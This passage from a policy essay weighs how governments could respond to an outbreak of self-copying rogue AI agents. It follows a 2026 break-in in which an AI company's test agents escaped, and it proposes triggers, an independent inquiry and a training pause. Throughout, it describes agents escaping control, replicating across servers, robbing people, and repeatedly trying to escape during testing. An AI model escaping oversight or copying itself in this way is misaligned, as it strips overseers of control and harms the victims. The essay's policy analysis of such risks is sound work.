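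As far as published accounts show, none of these reactions had become binding law. The problem was clear, and Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. But there may have been too many proposals, since each sponsor was asking colleagues to back a different measure.

Political preparation was missing. Before the break-in, the Trump administration had chosen a voluntary approach, with a June executive order that asked developers to submit advanced models for review (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). It kept to that approach afterwards, sending the companies draft standards in late July. By mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026), but senators were saying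 that none of the main AI bills was moving (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Industry resistance explains only part of this. On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Congress may still act. Democrats won control of it in November, and the new members take their seats in January. Unpassed bills lapse then, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, perhaps to more receptive members.

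Most of the bills targeted the largest developers, and none in the table would license hobbyists, contrary to the expectation that weak groups would suffer first. This was probably because everybody knew who was responsible. If an outbreak began with an unknown person's OpenClaw agent, nobody would know whom to target, and hobbyists would look much more like the culprits.

The binding measures fit the expectation better. In October, Homeland Security barred civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products, and in November the Commerce Department limited remote access to advanced chips. Both departments used powers they already had and aimed the measures at China. Neither was responding to the break-in, so the measures are weak evidence of how governments act in a crisis, but they suggest what a government finds easy.

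### Whether an outbreak would work as a warning shot

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could change what people and governments do about AI. Advocates of halting frontier AI have suggested criteria for a successful one. The event has to be likely enough to happen, and early enough for a response to matter. It should be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and react by wanting restraint instead of more AI. A suitable policy must also be ready.

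An outbreak like the invented one would easily meet some of these criteria. The laboratory trials make it plausible, and nobody could reasonably deny that AI was involved. It might also come in time, if clumsy agents built on small open models spread before more capable ones do.

How strongly the public reacted to an outbreak would depend on what the agents did. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then closed its pipeline. Drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. An attack on Ukraine's electricity grid in 2015 was technically more impressive, but it cut the power for only a few hours and left little impression outside the security profession. People would notice ten thousand agents emptying savings accounts, but the same number sending spam would probably pass unnoticed.

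It is more doubtful that an outbreak would seem sudden. The hypothetical outbreak takes 46 days to grow from 100 copies to 10,000, so the public would first hear about a few odd cases, then a few more. The incidents of 2026 have also made break-ins by agents less surprising.

The most serious doubt is whether preparation would lead to restraint. On 27 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others launched an alliance to build open AI security tools. Lau, Frame and colleagues report that the alliance cited Hugging Face's use of an open model during the break-in as evidence that defenders need such tools. That lesson is reasonable, but following it gives more people access to more capable AI. After an outbreak, companies selling AI defences would make the same argument to a much more frightened audience.

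### What Chernobyl had and COVID-19 lacked

International agreement requires even more. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted two binding conventions within five months, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. Fallout had crossed borders, and no one disputed its source. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. The remedy was obvious, and both Cold War blocs wanted it. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 had produced no treaty, largely because the harm stayed inside the United States. But it led American operators to set up an organization to inspect one another's plants, which became a model for a worldwide association after Chernobyl. A smaller accident can therefore lead to useful measures even when it doesn't produce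 a treaty.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank Chatham House, presents the response to COVID-19 as a failure to be avoided in future. The pandemic was large and urgent enough to bring governments together, but they argued over its origin, distrusted one another's experts and competed for vaccines. The report concludes that lasting agreements are most likely when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls on all the major powers alike, technical experts already have standing, and institutions for coordination already exist.

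A rogue outbreak would cross borders within hours, and self-copying agents would hurt China as well as the United States. But AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The closest bodies are the national AI safety institutes, which have formed a network but have no power to convene a treaty conference. Governments would also dispute who was to blame. Suppose somebody in Canada launches an agent that runs on a Chinese open model, rents American servers and robs people in India. Each government could truthfully say that part of the cause lay in another country. Governments had a similar dispute over COVID-19.

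### Drafts, triggers and expiry dates

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements before a crisis, with a fixed purpose and main duties and optional parts that negotiators can match to the crisis. They base this on an American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases, which was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty in 2016. For an outbreak of rogue AI agents, the optional parts might be an order to cut off agents, a duty to keep records, an inquiry and a pause in training. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* adds that a proposal should be short enough to anchor a negotiation, and that legislators' staff should have seen it before they need it.

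A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that activates emergency powers. Agreeing on it before a crisis saves time, which matters a great deal when the number of copies doubles every week. If someone had been counting the copies in the invented outbreak, a trigger of 1,000 would have activated emergency powers 23 days before governments first discussed the problem, and a trigger of 100 would have done so 46 days before.

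A low trigger for declaring an emergency causes more false alarms. Suppose a public testing body examines 50 suspicious clusters of agents a year and wrongly confirms 2% of them. That produces one false emergency a year, so if real outbreaks come once a decade, 10 of every 11 emergencies will be false. If a second body must confirm each finding, and it makes mistakes at the same rate but independently, false emergencies fall to one every 50 years and five of every six emergencies will be real. Two bodies that use the same software will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second should be in another country or use other methods.

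Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers to come with judicial limits and strict transparency. An expiry date adds modest protection. It forces a vote, but by then officials who like the power will have had years to defend it. Congress set many of the PATRIOT Act's new surveillance powers to expire in 2005, then made most of them permanent.

Expiry dates can also end measures that should stay. Faegre Drinker warned in September that legal protections for companies sharing information about software flaws would lapse at the end of that month unless Congress acted. It makes sense to put end dates on shutdown powers but not on duties to keep records and report incidents.

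### People who can use the powers

An independent body has to find out what happened. The US National Transportation Safety Board is a good model. It investigates aviation crashes but cannot punish anyone, and courts may not admit its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Under the same rule for AI incidents, the threat of lawsuits would discourage disclosure less, since engineers could speak to investigators more freely. Victims could still sue using other evidence.

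The investigator's independence should be written into law. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* notes that the government has dissolved or neglected several advisory bodies, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which lost its members in the middle of an investigation.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an essay published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that an inquiry into an AI incident could find much. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, because they understood every part of the spacecraft. The essay argues that AI developers train away bad behaviour without knowing what produced it. Events since then only partly support this. OpenAI could trace the break-in to particular decisions and to what its training had rewarded, but it could not have said which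 change would make the next model safe. An inquiry would still be well worth having, because it could establish how agents got out and what encouraged them.

Officials also need practice. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, lost its director in July, the month of the break-in, after three months in the job. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving such institutes a formal role in emergencies and enough funding to perform it. They also propose cross-border response teams and private channels between governments for when public diplomacy is too slow.

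Rehearsals show where these arrangements fail. In the exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), countries negotiated too slowly for the crisis, and governments depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use public funding and contracts as leverage to get more information from developers. Developers may also hesitate to tell one another about dangers because they fear antitrust law. To address this, a bill introduced in both houses in July would settle how that law applies to sharing information about frontier risks.

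An organisation could run a useful exercise in ten minutes by giving the people on call a copy of OpenAI's alert of 27 June and asking who has the authority to stop the test. If nobody is sure, the organisation has found an important gap in its preparation.

### The first 72 hours

Some advocates argue that whoever explains an event within 72 hours largely determines how the public understands it. They want to prepare an explanation that attributes such an event to how the industry develops AI, so that people don't dismiss it as one company's mistake.

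The research these advocates cite supports the general idea but not the 72-hour deadline, which is best treated as a rule of thumb. In experiments on television news, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that viewers who saw a story about a particular case tended to hold individuals responsible, while viewers who saw a story about general conditions more often held society or government responsible. His experiments compared kinds of coverage and did not measure how quickly an interpretation became fixed. Robert Entman's 1993 paper on framing, which they also cite, mainly defines the concept.

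The July break-in was hard to explain correctly within 72 hours. Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so anyone who explained it within 72 hours of the announcement did so without knowing that an AI company's test had caused it. The interpretation kept changing for months, and Anthropic moved away from its first account of its own incidents after further experiments.

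Blaming a company does not always lead people to propose a narrow remedy. On 31 August, the AI researcher Gary Marcus told PBS, in an interview by Brangham and Norris, that OpenAI "really screwed up" by failing to monitor its agents. He also called for industry-wide standards that would change over time, with criminal liability for companies that ignored them and caused harm.

It is still sensible to prepare an explanation, as long as it claims only what is known. For an outbreak that a hobbyist started, it might read:

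> One person launched this agent carelessly. The model it ran on can copy itself to new servers, and so can other models that anyone can download. Investigators do not yet know why it began copying itself. Until they do, we will not know whether the next model would do the same, even after we remove these copies.

Such a statement directs attention to the cause without inventing one. If the inquiry later found a fault that only one program had, the people who issued the statement would not have to retract it, though they would have to say that the danger was narrower than they feared. A single contrary finding could discredit an explanation that blamed the whole industry on the first day, though that explanation might be a more effective slogan.

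### A law that joins the two kinds of measure

Congress could combine these tools in one statute, pass it now and leave it dormant. For example, the statute could take effect once two testing bodies independently confirm that an agent has made at least 100 working copies of itself on machines that no responsible person supervises.

| Day | Agents at large | Cause of the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | model providers and hosts must cut off the copies and keep all records | an independent inquiry opens, and frontier training pauses |
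| 30 | weekly sweeps continue | the inquiry publishes first findings, and developers may apply to resume training |
| 60 | shutdown powers end unless Congress renews them | the inquiry continues |
| 180 | | the inquiry publishes its final report, and the training limits end unless Congress extends them |

The pause would cover any training, including reinforcement learning, that took a model's total above 10²⁵ operations, so a developer could not avoid it by adding a small run to a large finished model. To resume after day 30, a developer would have to give the inquiry the records it had requested. The developer would also have to show either that its next model did not share the cause found so far, or that its containment would hold if the model did. A developer that withheld records could not resume until the limits ended for everybody.

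Suppose the invented outbreak reaches the trigger of 100 copies, and the two bodies take a fortnight to notice and confirm it. By then there are 400 copies, of which 320 call commercial models and 80 run open weights. With the capture rates assumed earlier (90% and 40% a week), the commercial group falls below one copy after four weeks. The open-weight group keeps growing by 20% a week, so the outbreak is still under way when the powers expire on day 60, with about 380 copies, though that is far fewer than 10,000.

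Congress would therefore have to renew the powers when most of the visible damage had stopped and interest had faded. A better rule would extend them for short periods as long as both testing bodies certified that copies were still running, up to a limit of perhaps a year.

If the pause left a cluster of 20,000 chips idle for 30 days, it would waste about $29 million at $2 per chip-hour. The loss would be smaller in practice because developers would use many of those chips to serve customers or search for copies, but several companies would bear it whether or not their models were involved. This cost is the main argument for confirming an outbreak twice.

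The two triggers also need not be the same. An inquiry takes few resources and harms nobody even if it proves unnecessary, so it could begin whenever an agent broke into an outsider's systems. None of the 2026 incidents would have met the trigger of 100 copies, but several would have led to an inquiry, so the government would not have had to rely on what OpenAI and Anthropic decided to publish.

Joining the measures protects the inquiry and the pause from being forgotten once the agents have gone. It also makes the law harder to pass, because anyone opposed to limits on training would have to vote against the shutdown powers as well. Suppose a law containing only shutdown powers has a 40% chance of passing, and a joint law has a 25% chance. If *S* is the value of the shutdown powers and *C* the value of the measures aimed at the cause, the joint law is the better bet when:

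0.25 × (*S* + *C*) > 0.40 × *S*, which means *C* > 0.6 × *S*

The joint law is the better choice if the inquiry and the pause are worth more than about three-fifths as much as the shutdown powers. They are clearly worth that much to someone who expects much more capable agents within a few years, but someone who expects agents only to get better at spam might prefer the simpler law. The calculation assumes that Congress gets only one chance to act. If passing the simpler law made a second law easier to pass, it would be wiser to start with the simpler one.

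The statute would not apply abroad or affect models people had already downloaded. But it would give American negotiators something to offer, since the pause would already have begun when they asked other governments to match it.

### Reasons to doubt that preparation helps

A crisis may frighten people without correcting their beliefs about its cause. Frightened officials might then burden the most careful developers, who are the easiest to reach, or have the government build the same systems itself. The response to COVID-19 is a precedent. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that biosecurity experts had warned before 2020 about research that makes viruses more dangerous, and wanted to restrict it. COVID-19 killed millions, and many people thought a laboratory accident was at least a possible cause, yet as of August 2025 such research continued around the world with few restrictions.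 The issue had become more partisan, and perhaps harder to settle than before the pandemic.

So a ready proposal is not enough. But mistaken beliefs are a reason to explain the problem early, since nobody will have time to learn how agents copy themselves during a crisis. Legislators' beliefs do not seem hopeless, since several of the bills of July and September dealt with testing, audits or training, which is closer to the cause than a ban on hobbyists would have been.

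Other critics object to counting on a disaster, because hoping for one is callous and can become an excuse for putting off the slow work of persuading people. They are right, and persuasion can succeed without a disaster. Illinois enacted an AI safety law on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, and California's SB 53 was in force before any of the incidents. Wilkinson and colleagues call preparing for a crisis "explicitly second-best". But most of the work is the same as for passing laws now, because a legislator can introduce a well-drafted bill next month or keep it for an emergency.

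Repeated alarms may be a bigger danger than a missed one. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that when agents try slightly harder to escape each month, every attempt is old news by the time it happens. OpenAI has already acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing, and the next one probably wouldn't make the front page. A trigger written in advance helps because officials then compare events with a fixed threshold instead of with the previous month's. There is some evidence that clear thresholds affect ordinary people's judgment too. Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people saw climate change as more serious when shown whether a lake had frozen each winter than when shown a graph of temperatures.

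People who bring out a prepared plan after a disaster may also be suspected of exploiting the victims. *Will there be warning shots?* cites the invasion of Iraq as proof that a prepared group can greatly influence what a shocked country does, but the invasion is also the best reason to distrust such groups. Some American officials had wanted it before the attacks of September 2001 and pursued it afterwards, though Iraq's government was largely unrelated to the attacks.

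Advocates can reduce the suspicion by publishing their drafts before a crisis, so that critics have time to attack them. They should also have to show how each measure would have prevented or limited the event that prompted it. The invasion of Iraq would have failed that test. A pause in training would pass only if the inquiry found that developers' training methods had contributed to the outbreak. Advocates of a pause should say in advance that they would drop the demand if the inquiry found otherwise.
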